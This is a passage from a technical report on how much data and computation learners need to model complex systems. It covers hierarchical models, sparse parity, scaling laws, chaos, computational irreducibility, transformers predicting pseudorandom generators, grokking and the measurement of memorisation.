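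In a small case with two classes, three levels, three synonyms and groups of two, the bottom row has eight symbols. The program makes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 replacements with three options each, so each class has 3^7 = 2,187 possible inputs and the whole task has 4,374. In general, the number of possible inputs is *n* × *m*^((*d* − 1)/(*s* − 1)), where *n* is the number of classes.

Shallow networks learned such tasks only after training on a sizeable fraction of all possible inputs. The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with *d*, so these networks suffer the curse of dimensionality. Networks with more layers than the hierarchy has levels needed only about *n* × *m*^*L* examples, which is 54 in the small case. This number grows as a power of *d*, since *m*^*L* equals *d* raised to the power log *m*/log *s*.

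Cagnetta and colleagues explain the formula by counting. Because the rules are random, a given pair of neighbouring symbols at a given place turns up slightly more often in some classes than in others. Synonyms have the same imbalance because they stand for the same higher symbol. A learner that detects the imbalances can tell which pairs are synonyms and replace each pair with a single symbol, which halves the length of the input. Repeating this at every level gives the class.

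The imbalance has to be larger than the sampling noise. Suppose each level has *v* different symbols, so that there are *mv* possible groups. From a given class, *m*^*L* sequences of choices lead down to a given place, or about *m*^*L*/(*mv*) for each group. The relative size of the imbalance is one over the square root of the number for each group. Among *P* training examples, about *P*/(*nmv*) belong to a given class and have a given group in that place, and the relative size of the noise is one over the square root of that count. The noise is smaller than the imbalance once *P* exceeds *n* × *m*^*L*.

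With groups of two and 20 levels, *d* is 2^20 = 1,048,576, or about a million inputs. For ten classes, the formula gives these numbers:

| Synonyms per symbol (*m*) | Examples a deep network needs | Growth with input dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 10 million | *d* |
| 4 | about 10^13 | *d*² |
| 10 | 10^21 | *d*^3.3 |

Even with two synonyms there are about 10^315,653 possible inputs, and a shallow network would need a sizeable fraction of them. Depth greatly reduces the number of examples needed, but a number polynomial in *d* can still be more than anyone will ever collect. These figures are also a long extrapolation, because the formula was derived for large *m* and the experiments used hierarchies far shallower than 20 levels.

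The experiments support the explanation as well as the formula. When the researchers swapped groups in the input for their synonyms, the activity in the deeper layers of a trained network hardly changed. Networks became insensitive to these swaps at the same amount of training data at which they began to predict well. The researchers also set the rules so that every group was equally common in every class. Deep networks whose design matched the hierarchy then stayed close to chance, even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. A hierarchy is therefore not enough by itself, because some groups must also be more common in some classes than in others.

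Part of this is now proven. In *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) show that a deep convolutional network trained one layer at a time can learn these tasks from roughly *m*^*L* examples, in a number of steps polynomial in *d*. They assume that the designer knows the group size and builds the network to match, and that the rules meet some mild conditions. They do not prove that shallow networks must fail. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026) proves a similar result for residual networks, another common design, learning a different kind of hierarchy.

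It is less clear how closely real data resemble these tasks. Cagnetta and colleagues applied their formula to CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Assuming three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms, they estimated that a network would need between 1,000 and 30,000 pictures, which is comparable to what modern networks do need. But the team chose these values because they seemed reasonable, and the range is so wide that the match is weak evidence of a resemblance.

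### When finding the answer is harder than having the data

A learner can have all the data it needs and still be unable to find the answer in a reasonable time. The standard example is sparse parity. Suppose there are a million switches, and a lamp is on when an odd number of three particular switches are on. The other 999,997 do nothing. The learner sees random settings of the switches, each with the resulting state of the lamp, and has to find the three that matter.

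There are about 1.7 × 10^17 possible sets of three. Any wrong set predicts the lamp correctly half the time, so each example rules out about half of the wrong sets that remain. After 60 examples, the expected number of wrong sets left is about 0.14. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) points out that, in general, about *k* × log₂ *d* examples are enough to find *k* relevant inputs among *d*.

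As in the star puzzles, partial progress gives no signal. A set with two of the right switches and one wrong one still predicts the lamp only half the time. With three relevant switches, a computer that carries out 10^15 operations a second could still find the right set in minutes by testing one set after another. With ten, about 180 examples would be enough to identify the right set, but there are nearly 3 × 10^53 candidates, and testing them would take the same computer more than 10^20 times the age of the universe.

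A much faster method works if the data contain no errors. Give each switch an unknown that is 1 if the switch matters and 0 if it does not. Each example yields an equation in which the unknowns of the switches that are on add up to 1 if the lamp is on and 0 if it is off, in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Elimination, the school method of adding equations until each unknown stands alone, solves the system. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) states that this takes about *d* examples and *d*³ steps for *d* switches, which is a million examples and 10^18 steps here. This is far more than 60 examples, but both figures stay the same whether three switches matter or half a million.

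Elimination breaks down when some of the answers are wrong, because adding equations together also combines their errors. If 1% of the lamp readings are wrong, the sum of 100 equations is wrong about 43% of the time, and the sum of 1,000 is wrong almost exactly half the time. With a million unknowns, elimination may have to combine hundreds of thousands of equations. Measurements of natural systems always contain some noise. According to Barak and colleagues, researchers believe that even very slight noise makes the number of steps grow as *d* to a power proportional to *k*, whatever the method, and several encryption schemes depend on this being true.

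Neural networks do not normally use elimination, which has to combine particular examples exactly, because gradient descent averages the corrections from many examples. Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on parities of two to four relevant inputs (*k*) among 10, 20 or 30 in total (*d*). For every kind of network and every setting of the task, some step size led to a perfect solution within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the attempts. The number of steps grew roughly as *d* to a power proportional to *k*, which is close to the theoretical limit for methods that rely on averages. The growth was steeper on larger problems.

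For most of their training, these networks seemed to be learning nothing. Their error stayed near 50%, then dropped suddenly. Barak and colleagues show that each training step slightly strengthens the network's response to the relevant inputs, long before its predictions improve. If the networks had found the answer by luck, some would have found it early, but none did in a million runs.

*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) cites a conjecture by Abbe and colleagues about how much training standard networks of limited size need when the answer depends on *k* of *d* inputs. They expect the number of training steps to grow at least as *d*^(*k* − 1) and the smallest workable number of examples as *d*^(*k*/2). For three inputs among a million, that means about 10^12 steps and a billion examples, though 60 examples are enough in principle to determine the answer.

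As with multiplication, showing the learner intermediate results removes most of the difficulty. Suppose each example also recorded whether an odd number of the first two relevant switches were on, then of the first three, and so on up to ten. The learner would then have to find only one or two switches at a time. *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (2024) proves that training a transformer on such steps exponentially reduces the number of examples it needs. Danhofer and colleagues point out more generally that a learner can master any efficiently computable function if it has training data for each of the simple steps. This suggests that, for a natural system, measuring the stages between input and outcome could help more than recording more final outcomes.

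Partial effects help in a similar way. Danhofer and colleagues describe staircase functions, in which one input has an effect of its own, a second changes that effect, and a third changes the effect of the two together. Gradient descent can find the first input, then the second, then the third. A genetic disease in which each variant slightly raised the risk would therefore be much easier to learn than one in which ten variants mattered only in combination.

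### What training and prediction cost

The computation needed to train a network can be roughly estimated from just its number of parameters *N* and the number of training tokens *D*. To process one token, the network uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. Training with one pass through the data therefore takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) uses the same rule. Making a prediction takes about 2 × *N* operations for each token the network reads.

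Suppose a transformer with a billion parameters reads a million inputs, each as one token. At two operations per parameter per token, a prediction takes 2 × 10^15 operations, or two seconds on a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second.

For inputs this long, however, the rule omits most of the computation. In full attention, each layer of a transformer compares every position with every other, which for a million positions means 10^12 pairs. If each position is described by 1,000 numbers, each pair takes about 4,000 operations, half to compare the positions and half to pass information between them. A model with a billion parameters has about 80 layers of this size, so attention takes about 3 × 10^17 operations, some 160 times as many as the rule counts. With these included, the prediction takes more than five minutes on the same chip.

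Training on ten million such examples, the number in the first row of the table, would take about 10^25 operations. Ten thousand of these chips working at full speed could do that in less than two weeks. Training on the 10^13 examples in the second row would take the same chips about 30,000 years.

Comparing every pair of inputs is wasteful if the system has the kind of structure that makes it learnable. A network can instead combine neighbouring inputs two at a time, then combine the results in the same way. For a million inputs, this takes about a million combinations, and any two inputs meet within 20 levels. Dividing the input into a thousand blocks of a thousand inputs leaves only a million pairs of blocks to compare, but risks losing detail inside each block. Danhofer and colleagues note that attention in transformers already tends to concentrate on a few positions. But the designer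 has to know in advance which comparisons to skip, and a wrong guess may remove one that matters.

### What sets the pace of improvement

A language model's loss usually falls as *E* + *B*/*D*^*β*, where *D* is the amount of training text. *E* is the part of the loss that no amount of data can remove, *B* is a constant, and *β*, the scaling exponent, sets how quickly the rest shrinks. Halving the removable loss takes four times as much data if *β* is 0.5, and about a thousand times as much if *β* is 0.1. The classical rate for smooth functions has an exponent of *r*/*d*, which is practically zero for a million inputs. Measured exponents are far larger, so researchers have looked for the features of the data that determine them.

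In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) calculate the exponent from two properties of a text. The first is how quickly the statistical link between two words weakens with the distance between them. They find that the link between words *n* places apart shrinks roughly as *n*^(−*b*). As in the Random Hierarchy Model, a model can use a link only if it stands out from the sampling noise, which shrinks as *D*^(−1/2), where *D* is the amount of data. More data therefore lets the model use words further back, up to a distance that grows as *D*^(1/(2*b*)).

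The second property is how much the earlier words help predict the next one. The uncertainty about the next word, given the *n* words before it, shrinks as *n*^(−*g*). Substituting the usable distance for *n* gives a loss that falls as *D*^(−*g*/(2*b*)). For TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, *g* is 0.325 and *b* is 0.88, so the predicted exponent is 0.185. For Wikipedia articles it is 0.141. Both predictions agreed well with the loss of transformers the researchers trained on increasing amounts of these texts. At those exponents, halving the loss would take about 40 times as much data for the stories and 140 times as much for Wikipedia.

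The agreement is impressive because the theory has no adjustable constants. But direct counting is impossible for long stretches of text, so the researchers had to estimate *g* from the losses of trained models. The prediction is therefore not fully independent of the networks it describes. They also tested the theory only over distances of a few tens of tokens. Nobody has shown whether the same reasoning holds for contexts of 100,000 tokens or more, or for weather or DNA.

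Barkeshli and colleagues found that the loss can follow a power law even when nothing in the data does. They trained small transformers to predict the next point in random walks through a network of about 8,000 points joined by 50,000 random links. The loss still followed a power law, with an exponent of about 0.75 for the amount of data. This casts doubt on the popular explanation that the loss follows a power law because the data already contain power laws, such as the way word frequencies fall off from common words to rare ones.

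They then compared real text with simplified imitations of it. The simplest imitation was generated from a table of how often each token follows another. Loss fell as the number of parameters grew, with an exponent of about 0.5 on real text and about 0.98 on the simplest imitation. The exponent for the amount of data stayed near 0.5 for all the texts. In these experiments, simpler data mainly reduced the size of network needed.

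An exponent of 0.5 for text seems to contradict the 0.14 and 0.185 of the other theory. The texts and networks differed, but the fitting method probably matters too. Barkeshli and colleagues show that leaving out the constant *E* can make an exponent look less than half its actual size. They include *E* in their fits, while Cagnetta, Raventós and their co-authors compare their prediction with the total loss. Anyone using such a curve to predict how much data a larger project will need should therefore treat the exponent with caution.

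### Why these results do not settle any natural case

A worst-case bound describes the hardest function in a large class, and the atmosphere may be one of the easy ones. The encouraging results apply only if the system has the assumed structure. Nobody knows how many levels or synonyms would describe a genome, or whether that kind of hierarchy is a good description. The answer matters because ten million genomes with diagnoses could conceivably be collected, but 10^13 could not, since there are only about eight billion people.

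Most of the theory also assumes that examples are independent. Relatives share long stretches of DNA, and this afternoon's weather map looks much like this morning's, so such records contain less information than their size suggests. The bounds leave out constant factors, which can easily make a feasible requirement infeasible. They also cover only the difficulty of learning the function, and in a chaotic system even a perfectly learned function will not give a good long-range forecast if the starting measurements are slightly off.

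Another way to estimate how much data a network needs is to train it on growing amounts of data from the system itself and extrapolate the loss curve. This works when the loss falls steadily, as it does for language. But in the Random Hierarchy Model, the error stays close to chance until the number of examples approaches *n* × *m*^*L*, then drops sharply. Sparse parity shows a similar pattern over the course of training. If a network has learned nothing from a million genomes, we can't tell from the curve alone whether it needs twice as many or more than anyone could collect.

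## Processes that no learner can shortcut

Even a learner that has found a system's exact rule may be unable to predict what the system will do next year, because its starting measurements are too coarse or because following the rule takes too many steps. Some rules, such as those of good ciphers, are practically impossible to find from their output. More training data doesn't remove any of these obstacles. But they apply to people as much as to machines, and some are less restrictive than they first appear.

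### Errors that grow exponentially

One simple rule doubles a number between 0 and 1, drops any 1 in front of the decimal point, and repeats. Starting from 0.3, this gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and so on. Starting from 0.301 gives nearly the same numbers at first, but after eight steps the first series is at 0.8 and the second is at 0.056. An error of one thousandth in the starting number therefore ruins the forecast, even though the rule involves no chance.

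This is a simple chaotic system, in which tiny errors in the starting state grow exponentially. An error that starts at *δ*₀ and grows at a rate *λ* reaches *δ*₀ × e^(*λt*) after a time *t*. The Lyapunov time, 1/*λ*, is the time an error takes to grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7. If a forecast is useful until its error reaches some tolerance Δ, it lasts for a time ln(Δ/*δ*₀)/*λ*. Better instruments that make the starting error a thousand times smaller extend the forecast by ln(1,000)/*λ*, or about 6.9 Lyapunov times. The next thousandfold improvement adds only another 6.9. In the doubling example, *λ* is ln 2 per step, so three more correct decimal places add about ten steps.

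Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, point out that predicting a chaotic system in the long run would require infinitely precise measurements, which nobody can make. A learner with a slightly wrong rule does even worse, because every step adds an error that then grows. More data can improve the rule, but once the rule is good enough, how far ahead the learner can predict depends on how precisely the current state is measured.

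How much this matters depends on the Lyapunov time. If it is a day, even superb instruments will not make it possible to forecast next year, but if it is a million years, hardly anyone will notice the chaos. The rate at which errors grow is also an average, so some starting states are easier to forecast from than others. Researchers can use weather models to test how errors grow in the atmosphere.

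### Rules without a shortcut

A system can be hard to predict even when we know its exact starting state. The standard examples are cellular automata, such as the rows of black and white cells in the epiplexity experiments. In the simplest kind, a cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, and a rule assigns black or white to each, so there are 256 rules, numbered 0 to 255.

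Some cellular automata have a shortcut. Under rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. After two steps, its colour depends in the same way on the cells two places to either side, after four steps on the cells four places away, and so on for every power of two. Since 1,000,000 is the sum of seven powers of two, anyone can calculate the row a million steps ahead in seven jumps.

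Nobody has found a shortcut for rule 30, a cellular automaton that produces a random-looking pattern even when it starts from a single black cell. The scientist Stephen Wolfram argues in *Computation All the Way Down* that many systems have no shortcut, so the only way to learn what they will do is to run them. He calls this computational irreducibility, and in *Can AI Solve Science?* he describes it as a hard limit on what AI can do for science.

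Irreducibility is a conjecture for many systems. In 2019 it was unproven even for rule 30, Wolfram's favourite example. That year, in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) offered money for solutions to three problems about the rule that he had been wondering about for more than 35 years. One of them, according to Silicon UK's *Stephen Wolfram Announces $30,000 in Prizes in Rule 30 Contest*, is whether calculating the *n*th cell of the pattern's centre column takes an effort at least proportional to *n*.

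The case is stronger for rule 110, because mathematicians have proved that it is universal: with a suitable starting row, it can carry out any computation. A general shortcut for a universal system would speed up every program, and some programs provably cannot run much faster than they do. Zwirn and Delahaye show that a shortcut can speed up an *n*-step run of a universal machine by at most a factor of about (log *n*)².

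Zwirn and Delahaye also show that the usual definition of irreducibility needs correcting. If it means that every method must pass through exactly the same states as the system, then a program that passes through slightly different states and corrects the result at the end is a counterexample, even though it saves no work. And for any single question, the fastest program just prints a memorised answer, so the claim makes sense only for an unlimited series of questions. Zwirn and Delahaye propose a stricter definition and prove that, for any system that meets it, no method can reach the *n*th state faster than simulation does.

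*Prediction* (2010) goes further and reports a proof that most dynamical systems produce irreducible data, where "most" refers to systems picked at random from all possible ones. Like the example of the lamp whose million switches could have any wiring, the proof gives little evidence about systems that follow the laws of physics.

Irreducibility limits how fast a learner can predict, rather than how accurately. A learner that knows rule 110 can predict every cell by applying the rule. A computer that carries out a billion steps a second can stay far ahead of a natural process that takes one step a second.

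### What coarse-graining recovers

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld object that people rarely need to know the exact future. A physical model is usually right only down to a certain level of detail. They therefore looked for coarse-grained versions of all 256 rules, which describe blocks of cells and leave out the detail inside them.

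Their method divides the row into blocks of *N* cells and works out what each block becomes after *N* steps, given the blocks on either side. It then sorts the possible blocks into fewer categories. This works if the categories of three neighbouring blocks always determine the next category of the middle one, whatever details were discarded. That relationship is the new rule, and applying it to a simplified starting row gives the same answer as running the original rule and simplifying the result.

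Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells in threes and counted a block as black only if all three cells were black. They found that these blocks follow rule 128, under which a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black. A black region therefore loses one block at each end per step. We can predict, without running either rule, that a region 101 blocks wide will be gone after 51 steps of rule 128, or 153 steps of rule 146.

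They found coarse-grained versions of 240 of the 256 rules, including rules of every degree of complexity. They found none for the other 16, which include rule 30, and don't know whether more computing power would have changed that. Some of the versions only remove details that make no difference to the later pattern, so the behaviour stays as complex as before. The simplification of rule 146 is more useful because the details it discards do affect later cells, possibly for ever and across the whole row, but never affect which blocks are completely black.

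The result for rule 110 is much weaker than it sounds. Rule 110 never produces the sequence white, black, white, black, white, which can occur only in the starting row. Israeli and Goldenfeld put that sequence in one category and all other blocks of five in another. The coarse-grained version predicts that the first category will be empty after one step, dynamics they themselves call trivial. They also found versions that keep more of the pattern, but even with blocks of eleven cells they removed only 463 of the 2,048 possible blocks. Later accounts tend to leave this out. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008), for instance, reports that rule 110 became a much simpler predictable system.

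Nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible, so it cannot serve as an example of an irreducible system with an informative simple description. Israeli and Goldenfeld do give one such example, in which every cell carries a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128. Anyone who ignores the letters can easily predict the digits. But they built this system from two parts that don't interact, and the parts of natural systems usually do.

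Wolfram does not really disagree. He writes, in a passage reproduced in *Computational irreducibility and the limits to AI* (2024), that every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", and that science concentrates on them. It is still unclear whether these pockets contain the answers people want. A learner can only find pockets that exist, though it can search for them where no scientist has thought to look.

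### Steps that have to follow one another

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) separates parallel work, which more processors can speed up, from serial work, which they cannot. In its example, a thousand helpers can solve a thousand easy Sudoku puzzles as quickly as one helper solves one, but they are little help on a single hard puzzle in which each entry depends on the one before.

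Each layer of a transformer processes all positions at once, but the layers run one after another. In one pass, a transformer with 80 layers can therefore do only 80 rounds of work in sequence, however many parameters it has. A wide layer can fit several steps of a process into one round, but this soon becomes impractical. To jump *k* steps ahead in a cellular automaton, a layer could store the result for every arrangement of the 2*k* + 1 cells that can affect the answer. There are about two million arrangements for ten steps and about 3 × 10^60 for a hundred.

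Rule 90 has a shortcut, so a proof that some problems are serial has to rule out every possible shortcut. Liu and colleagues use a standard definition from the theory of computation. A problem is parallel if it can be solved by a circuit of simple gates whose gate count grows as a power of the input size *n* and whose number of layers grows only as a power of log *n*. A problem is inherently serial if an efficient step-by-step method can solve it but no such circuit can. Earlier researchers had proved that one pass through a transformer of fixed depth and limited numerical precision can do no more than a circuit with a constant number of layers.

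Nobody has proved that inherently serial problems exist, but most experts believe they do, and Liu and colleagues assume so. If they exist, predicting rule 110 is one of them, because it is P-complete, meaning it is at least as hard to make parallel as any other efficiently solvable problem. *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (2026) uses rule 110 to test language models for this reason. If the assumption holds, no fixed transformer can predict rule 110 correctly in a single pass for every starting row and number of steps. More training examples would not help, since they don't add layers.

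Liu and colleagues prove two new results. The first concerns diffusion models, which produce an image or other output by removing noise from it over many rounds. Even with infinitely many rounds, a diffusion model with a fixed-depth network can solve only problems that a circuit with a constant number of layers could solve, although the rounds look serial. The proof assumes a well-trained network and an output of fixed size. The second result is that some decision problems require serial work even to make an approximately optimal choice.

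The claim that many problems of practical interest are inherently serial is a hypothesis, as the paper's title indicates. For mechanics, the main argument is that colliding billiard balls can be arranged to act as a computer, so a fast parallel method for predicting all such collisions would also predict the result of every computation. But this is another worst case, and the molecules of a gas are not arranged like a computer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that parallel methods may work for most cases that occur in practice, or give good enough approximations.

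The limit also applies only to a single pass. When a language model writes out intermediate steps, it runs a new pass for every token, and each pass can use what the earlier ones wrote, so a thousand tokens allow a thousand passes in sequence. These steps give the model time to carry out a method it may already have, whereas the written steps in the multiplication networks' training data made the method learnable. A forecasting network gains time in the same way if it predicts one hour ahead and then uses its own output as the next input, although in a chaotic system its errors grow as it repeats this.

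Such a network has to keep track of everything that affects the future. Liu and colleagues give the example of a video model that predicts the next frame. The prediction is easy if the model has kept a record of where every object is and how it is moving. If it has lost track of a ball that rolled behind a wall, it has to replay all the collisions since the ball was last in view.

Experiments provide limited evidence for the theory. In *Beyond Memorization* (2025), networks saw a few rows of a cellular automaton and had to infer its rule and predict a later row. The test rules were absent from the training data, so the networks could not have memorised them. Most designs predicted the next row well, but accuracy fell sharply when they had to predict more steps ahead. Extra layers were crucial, and reusing layers or allowing more computing time also helped, up to a point. Liu and colleagues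 cite a comparison on mathematics questions in which one long chain of reasoning did better than a majority vote among many short ones of the same total length. This shows that serial work helps with such questions, but not that it is necessary.

### Processes built to look random

A stream cipher turns a short secret key into a long series of bits that looks random. The sender flips each bit of the message where the series has a 1, and the receiver, who has the same key, flips them back. Suppose a learner could predict the series from its first part. An eavesdropper who knew that a message began with a standard greeting could compare the greeting with the encrypted text to get the first bits of the series. The learner could then predict the rest, and the eavesdropper could read the whole message. So if a cipher is secure, no learner with realistic computing power can predict its output noticeably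 better than by flipping a coin.

A few hundred bits of a cipher's output normally give the learner enough information to rule out all but one 128-bit key. But there are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible keys, and a computer that tested 10^15 a second would need about 10^16 years to try them all. As with sparse parity, the data determine the answer long before anyone can find it. Nobody has proved that any practical cipher is secure in this sense, and confidence in these ciphers comes from decades of failed attacks.

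Many programs need numbers that look random but don't have to be secret, and they use weaker generators to produce them. The simplest kind multiplies the last number by a constant *a*, adds another constant *c*, and keeps the remainder after dividing by a third number *m*, the modulus. With *a* = 5, *c* = 3 and *m* = 16, starting from 1, the series is 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, ... Odd and even numbers alternate, although the series looks irregular. In general, if *m* is a power of two and the constants are well chosen, the last *k* binary digits repeat every 2^*k* steps.

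Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, describe these generators as a discrete counterpart of chaotic systems. They trained transformers on many such series, and the models learned to predict series with new values of *a* and *c* for moduli up to 2^32. In a small network trained with a modulus of 2,048, accuracy jumped each time the number of values in its input reached a power of two. The network copied the last *k* binary digits from the value 2^*k* places earlier and used the simplified series to work out the others. It found this binary pattern although its input was whole numbers.

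Permuted congruential generators are designed to hide this pattern. They run the same calculation, but shuffle and combine the binary digits of each number and output only some of them. The NumPy library uses one by default. Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, trained models with up to 50 million parameters on smaller versions, with moduli from 2^14 to 2^22. At a modulus of 2^16, the training data covered about one in 500 of the possible pairs of *a* and *c*. After seeing 128 numbers from a series with a pair not in the training data, the model predicted the next number almost perfectly.

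The models also seem to have learned some of the generator's structure. One of the shuffling steps rotates a number's binary digits, moving some from one end to the other. Inside the trained network, numbers that are rotations of each other, such as 00000111 and 00001110, had similar representations. But Tao and Barkeshli have not worked out the full method the network uses.

Larger moduli were harder to train on. At 2^20, a model trained from scratch was only 4% accurate after 75,000 steps. A model that started from the parameters learned at 2^18, with a few of the easier series mixed in at first, reached 97%. At 2^22, the largest modulus in the study, accuracy was about 93% after 1,279 numbers.

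The models needed about ½√*m* numbers from a series before they could predict the next with 90% accuracy. Modulus and internal state have the same number of bits, so each additional two bits of state double the requirement:

| Bits of internal state | Numbers needed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 128 | experiment |
| 22 | about 1,000 | experiment |
| 32 | about 33,000 | extrapolation |
| 64 | about 2 billion | extrapolation |
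| 128 (NumPy) | about 9 × 10^18 | extrapolation |

A computer can generate two billion numbers in seconds, but processing them with a neural network takes far longer. Full attention over 2^31 positions compares about 4.6 × 10^18 pairs in each layer. For a network of the size used in the study, a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need more than two years to process one series. Training on as many series as were used at 2^22 would take ten thousand such chips over 30,000 years. At 128 bits, just generating one series at a billion numbers a second would take almost 300 years.

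The extrapolation is long, because a modulus of 2^64 is four trillion times the largest in the experiments. A more efficient form of attention would also reduce the computation needed. If the model only has to beat random guessing by a fixed factor, the requirement grows more slowly, roughly as the cube root of *m*. But with 32-bit outputs a random guess is right once in four billion attempts, so even a model a thousand times better than that would be useless in practice.

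The square-root law describes how these networks work, not how hard the generators are to predict. Tao and Barkeshli cite an attack that recovers the internal state of NumPy's 128-bit generator from only 64 outputs, in at most 20,000 hours of processor time. That attack relied on knowing the generator's formula and the value of *a*. The transformers were given neither, and in this sense they go beyond published attacks. At the sizes in the study, however, brute force would also work. By Tao and Barkeshli's formula, someone who knows the type of generator could try every combination of *a*, *c* and starting state at a modulus of 2^22 in about 10^17 operations, which would take two minutes on the same chip.

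The experiments show that a series can look random to a person and still be predictable for a network that learned only by predicting the next number. They don't show this for secure ciphers, which Tao and Barkeshli leave for future work. Natural systems have no designer to find and remove their patterns, so they are more likely to resemble the weak generators than secure ciphers, although nobody can guarantee this.

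### Questions that stay answerable

*Prediction* gives the example of the air in an office, which contains about 10^25 molecules. The path of each molecule becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but anyone can forecast the room's temperature an hour from now. The same is true of the doubling example. After a thousand steps the number could be anything between 0 and 1, but for almost every starting value it is below 0.5 half the time. Averages and frequencies can therefore remain predictable long after the exact state has become unpredictable. A forecaster can estimate them from past records or by running the rule from many slightly different starting states and counting the outcomes.

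Some questions about what cannot happen can also be answered. A person can know without simulating rule 110 that one particular sequence of five cells will never reappear, and a physicist can exclude any future in which an isolated system gains energy. Exact forecasts are possible for up to a few Lyapunov times in a chaotic system, or for as many steps as a computer can run in an irreducible one.

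The test Israeli and Goldenfeld applied to their blocks also works for anything between the single molecule and the long-run average. A coarse description can be predicted on its own if the details it leaves out never change it, or change it so rarely that the forecast is still useful. A storm a thousand kilometres wide may pass this test for several days, but a single gust does not. The output of a secure cipher fails it at every level, and no feasible method can predict more than that about half the bits will be ones.

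Development from a genome seems to pass the test in many respects. An embryo goes through an enormous number of steps that depend on earlier ones, but identical twins, who start with almost the same DNA, end up looking very much alike. For the traits they share, small disturbances along the way must mostly die out instead of growing. Given enough examples, a learner might then be able to predict such a trait from the DNA without following every step.

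## Experiments on when networks stop memorising

Experimenters can tell memorising from modelling if they choose the training data. They can use random data, which leave nothing to model, or a task whose rule they know. Throughout training, they then measure how well the network does on examples it was trained on and on new ones. In these experiments networks can memorise a great deal, but they rely on memorisation less as the amount of data grows. Large language models still store some passages almost word for word.

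### Random labels and delayed generalisation

According to classical learning theory, the more easily a network can fit arbitrary labels, the further its performance on new cases may fall below its performance on the training data. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that deep networks can fit random labels, which is possible only by memorising them. Yet networks of the same kind generalise well when the labels are true, so the capacity to memorise a data set evidently does not determine whether a network will generalise. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, recount that this result made the classical guarantees useless for deep networks.

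In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues trained small transformers on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 7 + 8 = 3 on a 12-hour clock. The networks soon got the training examples right but kept failing on new ones. After much more training on the same examples, they began to get the new ones right too. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

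In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed how such a network does modular addition. They found circuits that represent numbers as waves, which Song and Ye (2026) call Fourier circuits in *Model Capacity Determines Grokking through Competing Memorisation and Generalisation Speeds*. For addition on a 12-hour clock, each number would become an angle, at 30 degrees per hour, and the network would work with the angle's sine and cosine. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles *x* and *y*. This takes only a few multiplications, because cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*, and a similar formula gives the sine.

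The network then scores each possible answer, with angle *z*, by cos(*x* + *y* − *z*). The right answer scores 1, but the hours on either side of it score 0.87. To separate them, the network repeats the calculation with angles that turn at other speeds and adds the scores. With a second set of angles at 150 degrees per hour, the right answer scores 2, its neighbours score 0, and no wrong answer scores more than 1. The method works for every pair of numbers, including pairs that never appeared in training.

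The parts of this method formed before accuracy on new sums improved, much as networks that learn sparse parity make progress before their error falls. Varma and colleagues argue that the network then stops using its memorised answers because of weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks all the parameters slightly at every step. Memorised answers form quickly but need larger parameters than the general method does, so weight decay gradually favours the general method. In rival explanations, the size of the parameters at the start of training matters more.

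Grokking shows that a network trained only on questions and right answers can go from memorising to modelling. The multiplication networks described earlier did not do this without intermediate steps. But modular arithmetic is an unusually easy case, with a short, exact rule and no noise.

### Memory measured in bits

A common test for memorising is whether a model can complete a passage from its training data. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) object in *How much do language models memorize?* that a correct completion proves little, because a model that continues "What is 2^100?" with the right 31 digits may have seen them before or worked them out. They therefore split what a model holds about its data into generalisation, which is information about the process that produced the data, and unintended memorisation, which is information about the particular data set. Unintended memorisation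 is close to what this report calls memorising, but it is quantified.

Morris and colleagues calculate the number from how well models compress a text. As in the definition of epiplexity, if a model gives a text probability *p*, the text takes about −log₂ *p* bits to store. They compare the trained model with a reference model that stands for general knowledge of the process. The unintended memorisation of a text is the number of bits it takes with the reference model alone, minus the number it takes with whichever of the two models predicts it better. If a passage takes 200 bits with the reference model and 150 with the trained one, the trained model has memorised 50 bits of it. If the passage takes 200 bits or more with the trained model, that model has memorised none of it.

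The result depends on the reference model, because any general knowledge that the trained model has and the reference model lacks will count as memory. For real text, Morris and colleagues used reference models trained on far more data, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Random data avoid the problem. Morris and colleagues made sequences of 64 tokens, each picked with equal probability from a list of 2,048. Each token therefore carries 11 bits, and each sequence carries 704. Nothing in one sequence helps to predict another, and the best possible reference model assigns every token equal probability. If a trained network can encode a sequence in fewer than 704 bits, it must have memorised some of it.

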